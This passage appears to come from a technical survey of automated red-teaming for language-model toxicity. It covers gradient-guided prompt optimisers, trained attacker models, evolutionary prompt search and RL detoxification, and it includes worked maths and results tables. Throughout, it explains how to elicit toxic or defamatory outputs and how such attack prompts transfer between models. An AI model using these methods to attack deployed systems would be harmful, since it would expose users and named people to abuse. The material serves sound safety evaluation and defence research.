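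In the first experiment, the researchers fixed the output and searched only for a prompt. Their toxic targets were 68 one-token, 332 two-token and 592 three-token comments from Civil Comments. They tried prompt lengths from two to eight tokens and ran each algorithm five times per target. A run succeeded only if the greedy completion was exactly the target. ARCA nearly always did best, and its relative lead was largest for the longer targets. On three-token targets, all three algorithms failed more often than not. GBDA succeeded less than 1% of the time on GPT-2 and found hardly any prompts for GPT-J.

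Some of these failures may be unavoidable, because some targets may not be the greedy completion of any prompt. Jones and colleagues therefore also report a normalised success rate, which excludes targets that no algorithm reached in any run. Suppose each algorithm gets five runs on each of ten targets, and only four of the targets are ever reached. An algorithm that succeeds in 12 of its 20 runs on those four has a normalised success rate of 60% and a plain success rate of 24% (12 of 50).

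For three-token targets on GPT-2, the normalised rates, averaged over prompt lengths, were 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA. Because the rates are normalised, ARCA's 58% is not the share of toxic comments it can reach, and all three figures depend on which algorithms were tested. A stronger fourth algorithm that reached more targets would have lowered them all. The comparison between the algorithms is more reliable, because at any given prompt length the normalisation multiplies all their plain rates by the same factor.

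In the same test with the names of the 100 US senators as targets, ARCA had a smaller lead over AutoPrompt, 72% to 58% on GPT-2. When Jones and colleagues allowed only lowercase prompt tokens, the rates fell to 55% and 30%. ARCA's lead was larger on this harder version, as it was with longer toxic comments. Many of the senator prompts exposed factual mistakes, such as a completion that named a former governor of Florida as the current one.

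The second experiment searched for a prompt of harmless tokens and a toxic completion together, with neither fixed in advance. ARCA found such pairs reliably for every combination of lengths and on both models, while AutoPrompt never found one. This mostly shows that AutoPrompt does not suit the task, because it has no autoregressive term to account for which output tokens the model is likely to generate. Someone with only AutoPrompt could still list toxic outputs and search for a prompt for each, as in the first experiment, where AutoPrompt did reasonably well. ARCA's main advantage is that it does not require such a list.

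The toxic completions fall into a few kinds. Some are just swearing after a prompt of ordinary words. Others are sweeping insults or accusations that follow the mention of an ethnic group, a nationality or a political camp. When the prompt opened with a celebrity's name, GPT-2 produced sexual remarks, racist remarks and accusations of serious crimes, including sexual offences. A company would least want its product to produce this last kind, because these completions make false claims about real people.

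Some of the successful searches, however, found harmless text. Jones and colleagues' examples include "guinea", which GPT-2 completes with "pig", and "winners and", which it completes with "losers". Raters had good reason to call "pig" toxic as an entire comment, but nobody would object to it after "guinea". The open search has a similar problem because it scores tokens one at a time. One completion listed as toxic is "black hole", after a prompt containing "quantum". The success rate in the first experiment counts every exact match, so it somewhat overstates how much toxic text the search found.

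In the first experiment, a successful ARCA search for a three-token output took 11.5 seconds on average, compared with 20.4 seconds for a GBDA run.

### Fourteen optimisers with equal computing power

Papers that introduce an algorithm usually report that it beats older ones, but their results are hard to compare because each paper uses its own models, targets and computing budget. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore ran 14 optimisers under the same conditions on four open chat models: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-26B. For each of 15 harmful requests, every optimiser searched for 20 tokens that made a chosen opening to a compliant answer as probable as possible. Each run could use about as much computation as one run of the original GCG.

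With three random starting points per request, this gave 180 tasks. Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the optimisers from 1 to 14 in each task by the lowest loss they reached, then averaged the ranks. Under their statistical test, two average ranks must differ by at least 1.48 for the difference to be significant.

PAL came first with an average rank of about 3, followed by MAC with 3.5 and GCG with 4.5. Only PAL's lead over GCG is statistically significant. PAL and MAC are both variants of GCG. MAC adds momentum, mixing each new gradient with those of earlier steps so that one misleading gradient has less effect. PAL changes how GCG samples candidates and tests 128 per step instead of 512, which leaves computation for more steps.

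HotFlip, the oldest method in the comparison, was significantly worse than all the others. It makes the swap that the gradient ranks highest without first computing the exact loss. GBDA again performed much worse than the best methods.

The most surprising result is that RAL, a version of PAL that proposes tokens at random instead of using the gradient, was statistically level with GCG, with an average rank of about 5. RAL tests its proposals exactly and keeps the best, so much of GCG's strength must come from testing many swaps rather than from using gradients to predict which are promising. PAL beat RAL by about two ranks, which suggests that gradients still help, but PAL also tests more candidates per step, so the comparison does not isolate the gradient's effect.

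RAL also eases one limit on this kind of search, the need for the model's gradients. It needs only the probability that the model assigns to the chosen text, which is much less information than a gradient but still more than many companies reveal about their models.

The benchmark measures how well an optimiser makes a model produce a text chosen in advance. It does not measure toxicity or test ARCA's ability to change the output during the search. The ranking may well hold for toxic targets too, because it hardly changed when Ben-Tov and Sharif moved to a very different task, making a search engine return a planted passage (the rank correlation was 0.94). The ranking was less stable when the compute budget was much smaller. At a thirtieth of the computation, its correlation with the full-budget ranking was only 0.58.

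This ranking may soon change. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov et al., 2026) reports that AI agents now design optimisers that outperform the published ones, mostly by recombining and tuning earlier methods.

### What the optimised prompts contain

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, used GCG to find out which texts a gibberish prompt can make a model write. They took 200 target texts from each of four sources and searched for a 20-token prompt that would produce each text. They tested two sizes each of Llama 2 and Vicuna, chat models from 2023. The table gives the share of prompts that made the model write the target text exactly.

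| Target texts | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats, profanity and other harmful strings | 81% | 77% | 55% | 42% |
| First sentences of Wikipedia articles | 66% | 71% | 40% | 30% |
| News headlines | 40% | 44% | 29% | 13% |
| First sentences of corporate emails | 35% | 35% | 20% | 13% |

The harmful strings were the easiest to force in all four models, even though the developers had trained these models to avoid objectionable text. Cherepanova and Zou conclude that such training may not cover inputs that look nothing like ordinary language. That seems right, but the table does not show that the models favour toxic text. Predictable texts were generally easier to force, and the harmful strings and the Wikipedia sentences were the most predictable of the four groups. The models produced target strings of random tokens less than 3% of the time.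 Shorter targets were also easier to force. Vicuna 7B produced 91% of the targets of up to ten tokens, but fewer than 20% of those longer than 22.

The prompts look random and have about the same perplexity as random tokens, but they have some structure. On average, about two of a prompt's 20 tokens also appear in the target text. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contain "wiki", which appears in none of the targets, and prompts for headlines sometimes contain "news" or "title". The search apparently uses what the model has learned about where such sentences come from.

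The successful prompts are also fragile. Removing or replacing a single token made more than 70% of them fail, and changing two or more made over 90% fail. Many of the Llama 2 prompts were full of punctuation, and deleting it made 97% of them fail.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, looked at what happens inside a model. They used GCG to find garbled prompts after which a model gives continuations nearly the same probabilities as it does after a natural prompt. They did this for 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters and for a small model they had trained on children's stories. For the sentence "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass.", the search found a jumble of 19 words that begins with "Bee Squeak" and ends with "dancers", followed by a full stop.

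They then removed one token at a time and measured how far the probabilities moved. In this example, removing the final full stop had an effect of 16.2 on their scale, while removing "Bee", the next most important token, had an effect of 2.8. Most prompts had one very influential token, often a punctuation mark, and many that hardly mattered, and the natural prompts showed the same pattern.

This need not contradict Cherepanova and Zou's finding that most prompts fail after a single change, because the two studies measured different things. Cherepanova and Zou required the exact target sentence, so a small shift in probability could cause a failure by changing one token. Melamed and colleagues measured the average shift in probability. A gibberish prompt can therefore lose a word and still have much the same effect on the model's output probabilities, even if it no longer produces the same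 sentence. This is more worrying for a toxicity audit than if the prompt simply stopped working, because the model may still produce a slightly different insult.

Optimised prompts contain rarer tokens than natural ones, and a simple classifier given only a few of the model's internal values identified them with high accuracy. Chat models process a garbled optimised prompt and its natural counterpart similarly in the early layers (the successive stages of computation) and differently in the middle ones, and arrive at similar predictions only in the last few. Melamed and colleagues switched off the internal values that best separated the two kinds of prompt, which impaired the models about as much on natural prompts as on optimised ones. The models therefore do not seem to have a separate mechanism for gibberish that a developer could remove.

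### Whether unnatural prompts matter

Users are very unlikely to type one of these strings by accident, especially since the strings are so fragile. Finding one also reveals little about the model, because there are far more possible prompts than short outputs. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 50,000 times as many three-token prompts as two-token outputs, and the ratio of GCG's 20-token prompts to ten-token sentences is far larger. We should therefore expect at least one prompt to produce any given short, fluent sentence, and Cherepanova and Zou found such prompts for harmless Wikipedia sentences too. A successful search shows that the model can write the toxic text, as almost any model that writes fluent English can, but not that it tends to.

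Jones and colleagues report that the prompts carry over to other models. They took 100 three-token prompts that GPT-2 completes with a two-token toxic comment and gave them to a version of GPT-3, a much larger model. GPT-3 wrote the identical comment for 4% of them and started with the same token for 50%. The researchers read its completions and judged about 20% of them toxic. This much agreement between the models would be surprising if the prompts exploited only quirks of GPT-2.

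This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the experiment that produced these prompts required them only to avoid the words of the target, not to be harmless. Jones and colleagues print ten randomly chosen GPT-2 prompts from it, and most contain a swearword, an insult or a sexual term. Any model trained to imitate web text could be expected to continue such prompts with more abuse. Jones and colleagues also do not report how often GPT-3 writes toxic text after other prompts with equally rude words, so it is hard to say how much of the 20% is due to the search. A similar doubt applies to the transfer of Wallace and colleagues' trigger from one GPT-2 model to another, because the trigger names the group that the model then insults.

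Starting a prompt with a celebrity's name and "is a", and allowing only a few more tokens, gives the search far less freedom, so the result is closer to what a user might write. These prompts are still far from natural, but they point to a specific weakness, such as a tendency to link a public figure with a crime, which a developer can test for with ordinary sentences. If those sentences also produce the accusation, the garbled prompt has helped find a problem that ordinary text can trigger.

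Someone who deliberately misuses a model does not care whether a prompt looks natural, and Wallace and colleagues point out that people with no technical skill can use a universal trigger once somebody has published it. For insults, the harm is fairly limited, because a person who pastes in a strange string expects the abuse that follows. The harm is greater when an attacker can slip the string into text that the model processes for someone else. But the properties that make these prompts unnatural also make them easier to detect. Cherepanova and Zou suggest removing punctuation as a simple defence, and Melamed and colleagues suggest a classifier that raises an alarm while the model is still processing the prompt.

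Searching on a better model may produce more natural prompts. Jones and colleagues compared prompts that elicit two-token toxic comments from GPT-2 and GPT-J, found without a fluency term in the objective, and measured how natural they were by their perplexity under GPT-3. The GPT-J prompts had lower perplexity at every prompt length, on average by a factor of about six, though many were still fragments containing a swearword. Jones and colleagues suggest using a stronger language model to keep the search close to natural text.

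## Search by attacker models and by evolution

Gradient-guided search needs access to a model's internals, and most of the prompts it finds are gibberish. A second language model can write the prompts instead. This attacker model sends a prompt to the target, a toxicity scorer rates the reply, and the score guides what the attacker writes next. This search needs only the target's replies, and the prompts are usually readable. But an attacker trained this way tends to find one prompt that works and repeat it, and much of the later research is about preventing this.

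### A language model that writes the questions

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail. Gopher was also the attacker, and a smaller version of it scored the chatbot's replies. The researchers decided against using Perspective API to score the replies because it did not consider the earlier conversation and did a poor job of rating them.

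In the simplest variant, the attacker continued the text "List of questions to ask someone:". Of 500,000 questions produced this way, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. Nobody had told the attacker to be provocative, so many of these were questions a user might well ask.

The other variants build on those results. One puts five of the earlier questions into the attacker's prompt as examples, favouring those that drew more offensive replies. If r is the offensiveness score of the reply, the chance of picking a question is proportional to e^(r/0.1), so a question whose reply scored 0.9 is about 55 times as likely to be picked as one whose reply scored 0.5. This variant drew offensive replies more often, and its questions stayed about as varied. Another variant, which trains the attacker on the successful questions, did about as well, but its questions were less varied.

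The last variant uses reinforcement learning. The attacker writes a question, the target replies, and training makes high-scoring questions more probable. Perez and colleagues added a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the attacker's output probabilities move away from their starting values. With the weakest penalty they tried, more than 40% of the replies were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as effective and as varied as those written by paid human testers.

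The human testers also asked offensive questions far more often, in 36% of cases, compared with at most 19% for reinforcement learning and 2.3% for the simplest variant. Offensive replies to polite questions are more useful to find, because an ordinary user could encounter them.

Readable questions also help explain a failure. The chatbot kept telling a joke about dyslexic people, which Perez and colleagues found 546 times in Gopher's training text. A developer can delete those copies before training the next model. The percentages are now mostly of historical interest, because Gopher had no safety training and relied only on a written introduction to make it behave like a polite chatbot.

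### Why maximising the reward narrows the search

Let T(x, o) be the toxicity score of a reply o to a prompt x. The target samples its replies, so the attacker's reward is an average over them:

R(x) = the expected value of T(x, o), with o sampled from the target's replies to x

If π(x) is the probability that the attacker writes prompt x, and R(x) is the reward for x, ordinary reinforcement learning maximises Σ π(x) R(x). This is a weighted average of the rewards, so it can't exceed the largest reward, and it equals that reward only if the attacker always writes the best prompt. Repeating that prompt is therefore the correct solution to this objective, and better training would not prevent it.

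Suppose only three prompts exist, with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The table shows how often four different attackers would write each one.

| Attacker | Prompt A (0.9) | Prompt B (0.8) | Prompt C (0.1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the reward | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Weak KL penalty (β = 0.1) | 73% | 27% | under 0.1% | 0.87 |
| Strong KL penalty (β = 1) | 42% | 38% | 19% | 0.71 |
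| Samples in proportion to the reward | 50% | 44% | 6% | 0.81 |

The pure maximiser never shows the developer prompt B, which is nearly as harmful as A and may have a completely different cause.

With a KL penalty of weight β, the best attacker writes prompt x with probability proportional to π_ref(x) e^(R(x)/β), where π_ref is the original model. The table assumes that the original model writes all three prompts equally often. A strong penalty restores variety, but the attacker then writes a harmless prompt in 19% of its attempts. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, observed the same trade-off in practice, with more varied prompts but much less toxic output.

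### Rewarding novelty

Hong and colleagues reward the attacker for prompts that differ from its earlier ones. They measure similarity by shared word sequences and by closeness in meaning (using sentence embeddings), and subtract both measures from the reward. They also reward randomness.

In the example, suppose the attacker has written A so often that A's similarity penalty reaches 0.2. A's total reward is then 0.7, so B, with 0.8, becomes the better choice. Repeating B lowers its reward too, so the attacker has to look for other prompts.

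With GPT-2 as both attacker and target, this method drew about as many toxic replies as ordinary reinforcement learning but used much more varied prompts. Against models trained to follow instructions, it drew more toxic replies than ordinary reinforcement learning and again used more varied prompts.

Later comparisons are less favourable. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, reran the method against a small Qwen model and found only four distinct successful prompts among 1,024, compared with three for ordinary reinforcement learning. They were promoting a rival method, which may partly explain the poorer result, but so may the way they counted. Hong and colleagues assessed the prompts written throughout training, while Kwon and colleagues sampled from the finished attacker. An attacker that moves from one trick to the next during training can produce a varied set of prompts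 even if it uses only one trick at a time. Anyone using a novelty bonus should therefore keep all the prompts from training as well as the final model.

### Sampling in proportion to the reward

A GFlowNet (generative flow network) changes the goal. It trains the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward:

π(x) = R(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts

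In the example, Z is 1.8, so A gets 0.9/1.8, or 50%, and B gets 44%. The average reward falls only from 0.90 under pure maximisation to 0.81, and the developer sees both failures. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) first applied the method to attacker models in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*. They also wanted the prompts to read naturally, because a simple filter can block text with high perplexity.

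The usual training loss for one prompt is (log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))², which is zero when the probability is right. Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible prompts, so the program has to learn Z along with the attacker, and a poor estimate makes training unstable. Kwon and colleagues remove Z by comparing two prompts at a time:

loss = [log(π(x₁)/π(x₂)) − log(R(x₁)/R(x₂))]²

If an attacker writes A 98% of the time and B 1% of the time, the ratio of their probabilities is 98, but the ratio of their rewards is only 1.125. The loss is about 20, and training to reduce it pushes the two probabilities closer together. At 50% and 44%, the loss is about zero. Kwon and colleagues prove that this version has the same ideal solution as the original.

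They also skip pairs with nearly equal rewards, because the difference may be due to chance variation in the target's replies. In the example, the program might skip comparing A with B but still compare each with C, which is enough to determine all three probabilities.

Gibberish is a further problem because the scorer often gave it a toxicity of 0.2 or 0.3. When Kwon and colleagues used this reward unchanged, the attacker found no successful prompts. Proportional sampling seems especially vulnerable to this error. If the example also contained 100 nonsense prompts with a reward of 0.2 each, they would make up 92% of the attacker's output, while a pure maximiser would produce none of them. The remedy is to set a prompt's reward to zero if its least probable tokens, according to an ordinary language model, have too low an average probability.

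For the main comparison, each attacker wrote 1,024 prompts. A prompt succeeded if five replies to it had an average score above 0.5, and successful prompts with similar meanings counted as one.

| Attacker | Successful prompts | Distinct successful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus | 37% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 94% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

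Three of these attackers have almost identical success rates, so a developer who looked only at success rate would miss the difference between finding three failures and finding 134. The exact counts depend on how similar two prompts must be to count as one. The target had only 1.5 billion parameters, and success was much rarer on some models that the attacker had not trained against, at about 15% for Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B.

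### Do attackers always lose variety?

Two studies from 2026 measured variety in newer attackers, and their results differ. Both cover harmful requests in general rather than toxicity alone.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to attack a smaller model, which was trained to resist. The attacker was rewarded only for successful attacks. To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight prompts for each of 26 harmful requests and calculated how far apart the eight were in meaning. By the end of training, this distance had fallen by 37% to 39% in all three runs, and the share of requests on which the first attempt succeeded had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

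In two of the runs, the prompts became more varied, by as much as 66%, before they became less varied, and a developer who checked only at that earlier point would have seen no problem. Part of the later decline may come from length, because the prompts grew and longer prompts tend to score as more alike. Comparing prompts of similar length reduces the loss of variety to about 30%. Tava also decided to stop training after seeing interim results, which makes the statistical tests look stronger than they are.

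Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, found a much smaller loss of variety. Reinforcement learning raised their attacker's success rate from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goals it had trained on, and its successful prompts were only slightly less varied than those of the untrained model. Among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also produced more varied prompts.

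The instructions probably account for much of the difference. Tava gave the attacker a request and left the tactic open. Padmakumar and colleagues used more than 36,000 instructions that combined specific examples of a goal with different tactics, so an attacker that followed them could hardly write the same thing every time. Varying the instructions seems a simpler way to prevent repetition than changing the reward. Adding a reward for variety helped in some of their runs, but others collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

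### Auditing a model through its replies

Attacker models can also search for a harmless prompt with a toxic completion, the task Jones and colleagues designed for ARCA. In *CALM*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this for target models whose gradients and probabilities they cannot see. They reward their attacker, GPT-2, when the prompt passes a toxicity check and the target's output fails it. In the toxicity experiment, every prompt begins with the name of a US senator.

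Early in the search, almost every prompt gets no reward, so the attacker has little to learn from. Zheng and colleagues therefore add a novelty bonus for individual tokens. They train a small network to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights, and use the prediction error as the bonus, since it is small for tokens that have appeared often and large for unfamiliar ones.

Against Llama 3 8B, the attacker reached more than 80% of the maximum reward after about 15,000 queries. It did better than both ordinary reinforcement learning and Hong and colleagues' method, whose bonus for novel sentences made the results worse on this task. The attacker, GPT-2, is much smaller than Llama 3, so an attacker does not need to be as capable as its target.

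Zheng and colleagues check for toxicity with a list of banned words because an optimiser can fool a neural classifier, which is much the same reason that Jones and colleagues scored tokens separately. But a word list can't establish that a prompt is harmless. One published prompt describes a senator as someone "who has been accused four times over two decades", and the target only names the offence. Another output counts as toxic although it describes somebody speaking out against sexual harassment. The 80% therefore includes prompts that already contain an accusation and outputs that abuse nobody.

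Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, try to find failures that could arise in ordinary conversation. They borrow the idea from tests of self-driving cars, which look for likely accidents rather than bizarre ones. Each search starts with a harmless Reddit conversation. The attacker continues it, the target continues from there, and the reward has three parts:

- how unsafe the target's text is
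- how unsafe the attacker's and the target's texts are when read together
- how probable the target finds the attacker's text, per token

The combined score catches cases where each half is harmless alone, such as a question about a group of people followed by a one-word answer. The probability term is the same kind of fluency measure that ARCA can add to its objective, but here it trains an attacker to write natural text in general instead of making one prompt more natural. Computing this term requires the target's token probabilities during training.

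In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate was about five times that of earlier methods, and the prompts were 2.1 times as probable. Hardy and colleagues also found that natural prompts led to unsafe text more often than unnatural ones, even though an attacker trained for toxicity alone drifts towards unnatural text. Requiring natural prompts therefore need not weaken the search much. However, probability was measured with the target model, which was trained mostly on web text, and people may write to a chatbot quite differently.

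### Evolving a population of prompts

Evolutionary search leaves the attacker untrained and improves the prompts instead. Shelar and Desell's ToxSearch starts with 100 questions drawn from two collections of harmful questions. It sends each one to the target, Llama 3.1 8B, and uses the Perspective API score of the reply as the question's fitness. Then it repeats a cycle:

1. Choose two or three parents, mixing high-scoring prompts with weaker ones.
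2. Have a second copy of Llama rewrite each parent in several ways (mutation) and combine pairs of parents (crossover).
3. Score the target's reply to every new prompt.
4. Keep the prompts that score well relative to the best so far, and discard the rest.

Some mutations replace a word with its opposite, turning "Why are some gardeners generous?" into "Why are some gardeners greedy?" Others paraphrase the prompt or translate it into Hindi and back. The program selects more of the weaker parents to widen the search when the best score stops rising, and more of the stronger ones when the average score falls.

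For every kind of mutation and crossover, new prompts scored lower on average than their parents. The search still makes progress because selection keeps the rare improvements. Small word changes were the most efficient. The rewriting model also has safety training. It refused or garbled more than half of the requests to add spelling mistakes, but less than 5% of those to replace a word with its opposite. Showing it the ten best prompts so far and asking for another produced the most high-scoring prompts, but 44% of those attempts failed.

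Evolutionary search can narrow to a few kinds of prompt, just as reinforcement learning does. Early versions of ToxSearch kept the population at a fixed size, soon converged on a single topic and found no toxic replies. In a later version, described in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (2026), Shelar and Desell divide the population into species. A new prompt joins a species if its meaning and the scores of its reply are close enough to those of the species' best member. Unusual prompts go into a reserve, where they can form new species. No species can hold more than 25 prompts, so a successful topic cannot crowd out the others. Species that become too similar merge, and those that stop improving no longer supply parents for new prompts.

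Over five runs of each version, the highest toxicity score rose from 0.47 to 0.73, and the prompts covered more topics. Most of the population did not become more toxic, as the 95th percentile was about 0.30 in both versions. The gain in the highest score may be smaller than it looks, because the original ToxSearch had reached 0.60 in a separate set of ten runs.

Shelar and Desell then gave 437 of the best prompts from the original version to six other models. The average toxicity was 0.342 on the model used in the search and between 0.158 and 0.240 on the others. They describe this as a drop of roughly half on most models, though the median drop is closer to 45%. Some of the drop is probably an artefact of how the search selected prompts. It scored each prompt on one sampled reply and kept the high scorers, so luck inflates the 0.342 average. A second test on the same model would probably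 have produced a lower figure too.

Similarity between models did not help the prompts transfer. An unrelated Qwen model had the highest average toxicity, while two small Llama models refused 26% and 44% of the prompts. Even the original average of 0.342 is well below the usual threshold of 0.5, so most of these prompts did not produce a reply that other studies would count as toxic.

### How these methods compare with gradient-guided search

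| | Gradient-guided search (ARCA) | Trained attacker | Evolution (ToxSearch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the target | Gradients | Replies, and for ASTPrompter also probabilities | Replies |
| Cost | Up to 8,000 exact scores and as many gradients per search | About 15,000 queries to train CALM, then very little per prompt | Roughly 1,100 to 1,800 new prompts per run |
| Prompts | Mostly gibberish | Usually readable | Readable, often hostile |
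| Main gap in coverage | One prompt-output pair per search | Repeats what already works | Stays close to its starting questions |

Which method is faster depends on how many prompts a developer wants. ARCA can find one prompt for a particular output in seconds, without training. An attacker model takes a lot of computation to train, but Du, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Atoxia* that, once trained, it takes hardly longer to write ten prompts than one. Those prompts may all be alike, so a better measure of efficiency is the number of prompts needed to find each distinct failure. In Kwon and colleagues' test, 1,024 prompts from ordinary reinforcement learning revealed three distinct failures, or one for every 341 prompts, while Stable-GFlowNet revealed one for every eight.

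Using an attacker model does not guarantee natural prompts either. Some of the prompts that CALM found for eliciting senators' names contain strings of meaningless syllables, because only a KL penalty in its reward favours fluency. ToxSearch's prompts are grammatical, but many openly ask for something hateful, since its fitness score does not assess the prompt. A user with no harmful intent is unlikely to send either kind of prompt.

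Unlike gradient-guided search, an attacker model rarely produces strings that look nothing like language, and the filters that keep its prompts fluent are designed to exclude them. Cherepanova and Zou suspect that safety training does not cover such strings, so a developer who expects deliberate misuse needs both kinds of search.

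## Fine-tuning a model against a toxicity reward

A common way to make a model less toxic is to fine-tune it with reinforcement learning. The same method is used to train attacker models, but here the sign of the toxicity score is reversed so that clean text earns the reward. On a small GPT-2 model, this cut the share of toxic prompts with at least one toxic completion from 70% to 4%. Larger chat models have improved much less, and the largest reported improvements come from studies that measure toxicity in similar ways for the reward and the final evaluation.

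### The training loop

Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model in training gives completion y after prompt x, and π₀(y | x) the probability under the original model. The reward r(x, y) is high for clean text and low for toxic text. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Sample completions from the current model for a batch of prompts.
2. Score each completion and subtract a KL penalty, β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), where β is a weight that the developer chooses.
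3. Subtract a baseline, which is roughly the reward the model would have got anyway. The result is the completion's advantage, A.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to raise log π(y | x) where A is positive and lower it where A is negative, in proportion to A.

Suppose a prompt has only two continuations, a toxic one with probability 0.3 and reward −1, and a clean one with probability 0.7 and reward +1. The average reward is 0.4. Using that as the baseline and ignoring the penalty, a clean sample has an advantage of 0.6 and a toxic one −1.4. The baseline matters more when all rewards are positive. If the toxic text scored 0.1 and the clean text 0.9, training without a baseline would make the toxic text more likely each time it was sampled, though with a weaker push than the clean text gets. Over many samples the clean text would still become more likely overall, but the updates would be much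 noisier.

The fine-tuning loop needs only a score for each finished text, not the scorer's gradients, so researchers can use a commercial service such as Perspective API as the reward.

### What the KL penalty does to the optimum

Training a model on reward alone does nothing to keep its prose normal. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the model that maximises reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, which is also why attacker models repeat themselves. A better reward model would not help, because even a perfect one has a highest-scoring text. Toxicity rewards also barely distinguish between clean texts, since a sensible sentence and a meaningless syllable repeated twenty times are equally harmless.

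The KL penalty changes the objective to

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π / π₀) over completions drawn from π. Both terms are averages over the same completions, so they combine:

J(π) = E[r − β log(π / π₀)] = β E[log(π₀ e^(r/β) / π)]

The expression π₀ e^(r/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to 1. Let Z(x) be its sum over all completions, and define π* = π₀ e^(r/β) / Z. Substituting gives

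J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The maximum is therefore at

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Korbak and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) all give versions of this proof.

In the example with two continuations and β = 1, the toxic one gets a weight of 0.3 × e⁻¹ = 0.110 and the clean one gets 0.7 × e¹ = 1.903. The toxic continuation's share of the total weight is 0.110 / 2.013, or about 5.5%. At β = 0.5 the weights are 0.041 and 5.172, and the share falls to 0.8%. The next table compares the optimum for β = 1 with two alternatives.

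| Model | Toxic share | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Optimum | 5.5% | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Never toxic | 0% | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

Removing the last 5.5% would raise the reward by 0.11 but increase the divergence by another 0.17. At the optimum, every completion that the original model could write keeps a nonzero probability, however small β is. This kind of detoxification makes toxic text rare, but a deliberate search may still find it.

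The formula also explains why a detoxified model can stay fluent. If two clean completions have the same reward, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the one that was more likely under the original model remains more likely by the same ratio.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. This reading is useful in practice because it separates two kinds of failure. The reward may define the wrong target, or the training may not get close to the target. More training helps only with the second kind.

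### Keeping each update small

A large step based on one noisy batch can ruin a model. Most of the studies here therefore use PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Let ρ be the new probability of a sampled token divided by its probability before the update. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where clip keeps ρ within the stated range and ε is usually 0.1 or 0.2.

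If the toxic continuation is a single token with probability 0.30 and advantage −2, and ε = 0.1, then lowering its probability to 0.27 improves the objective from −2 to −1.8, but lowering it further brings no more gain. If the update raises the probability instead, the full penalty still applies, because PPO takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values. If each round cuts the probability by a tenth, it would take about 16 rounds to fall from 0.30 to 0.055. Clipping limits the change in each round, and the KL penalty limits the total distance from the original model.

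As *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, PPO in practice also trains a value function, a network that predicts the reward from the text so far. PPO uses these predictions as the baseline.

### Reinforce-Detoxify

Faal and colleagues' method, Reinforce-Detoxify, differs from standard PPO in its reward model and its baseline. They worried that toxicity scorers often treat the mere mention of a minority as a sign of abuse, which would teach a model to avoid the subject. They therefore trained their reward model, a 110-million-parameter version of BERT, on six tasks at once. Two of the tasks are to decide whether a comment is toxic and to name the kind of toxicity, such as a threat or an insult. The other four are to recognise which gender, religion, race or ethnicity, and sexual orientation a comment mentions. The tasks share one network, but each has its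 own small output layer. They hoped that learning to recognise identity would make the network rely on it less when judging toxicity.

Only 405,130 of the 1.8 million Civil Comments have identity labels. Faal and colleagues trained on the five harder tasks for two passes through the data, then on all six for three more. The reinforcement learning stage uses only the toxic-or-not output.

They detoxified the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. It wrote completions of up to 20 tokens for prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, except for 4,000 prompts that they kept for testing. They used the reward of the model's greedy completion as the baseline instead of a value function, so they did not have to train a second network. In the earlier example, the greedy completion is clean and has a reward of +1, so a clean sample has an advantage of 0 and a toxic one has −2. If the greedy completion were toxic, a clean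 sample would have an advantage of +2. The model therefore learns mainly from samples that score higher or lower than its greedy completion.

The weight of the KL penalty adapts during training. Faal and colleagues chose a target divergence of 18 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and updated β after each batch:

e = clip(KL/18 − 1, −0.1, 0.1), then β ← β(1 + 0.1e)

β starts at 0.1. It rises by up to 1% when the model has moved too far from the original and falls by up to 1% when the model is still close to it.

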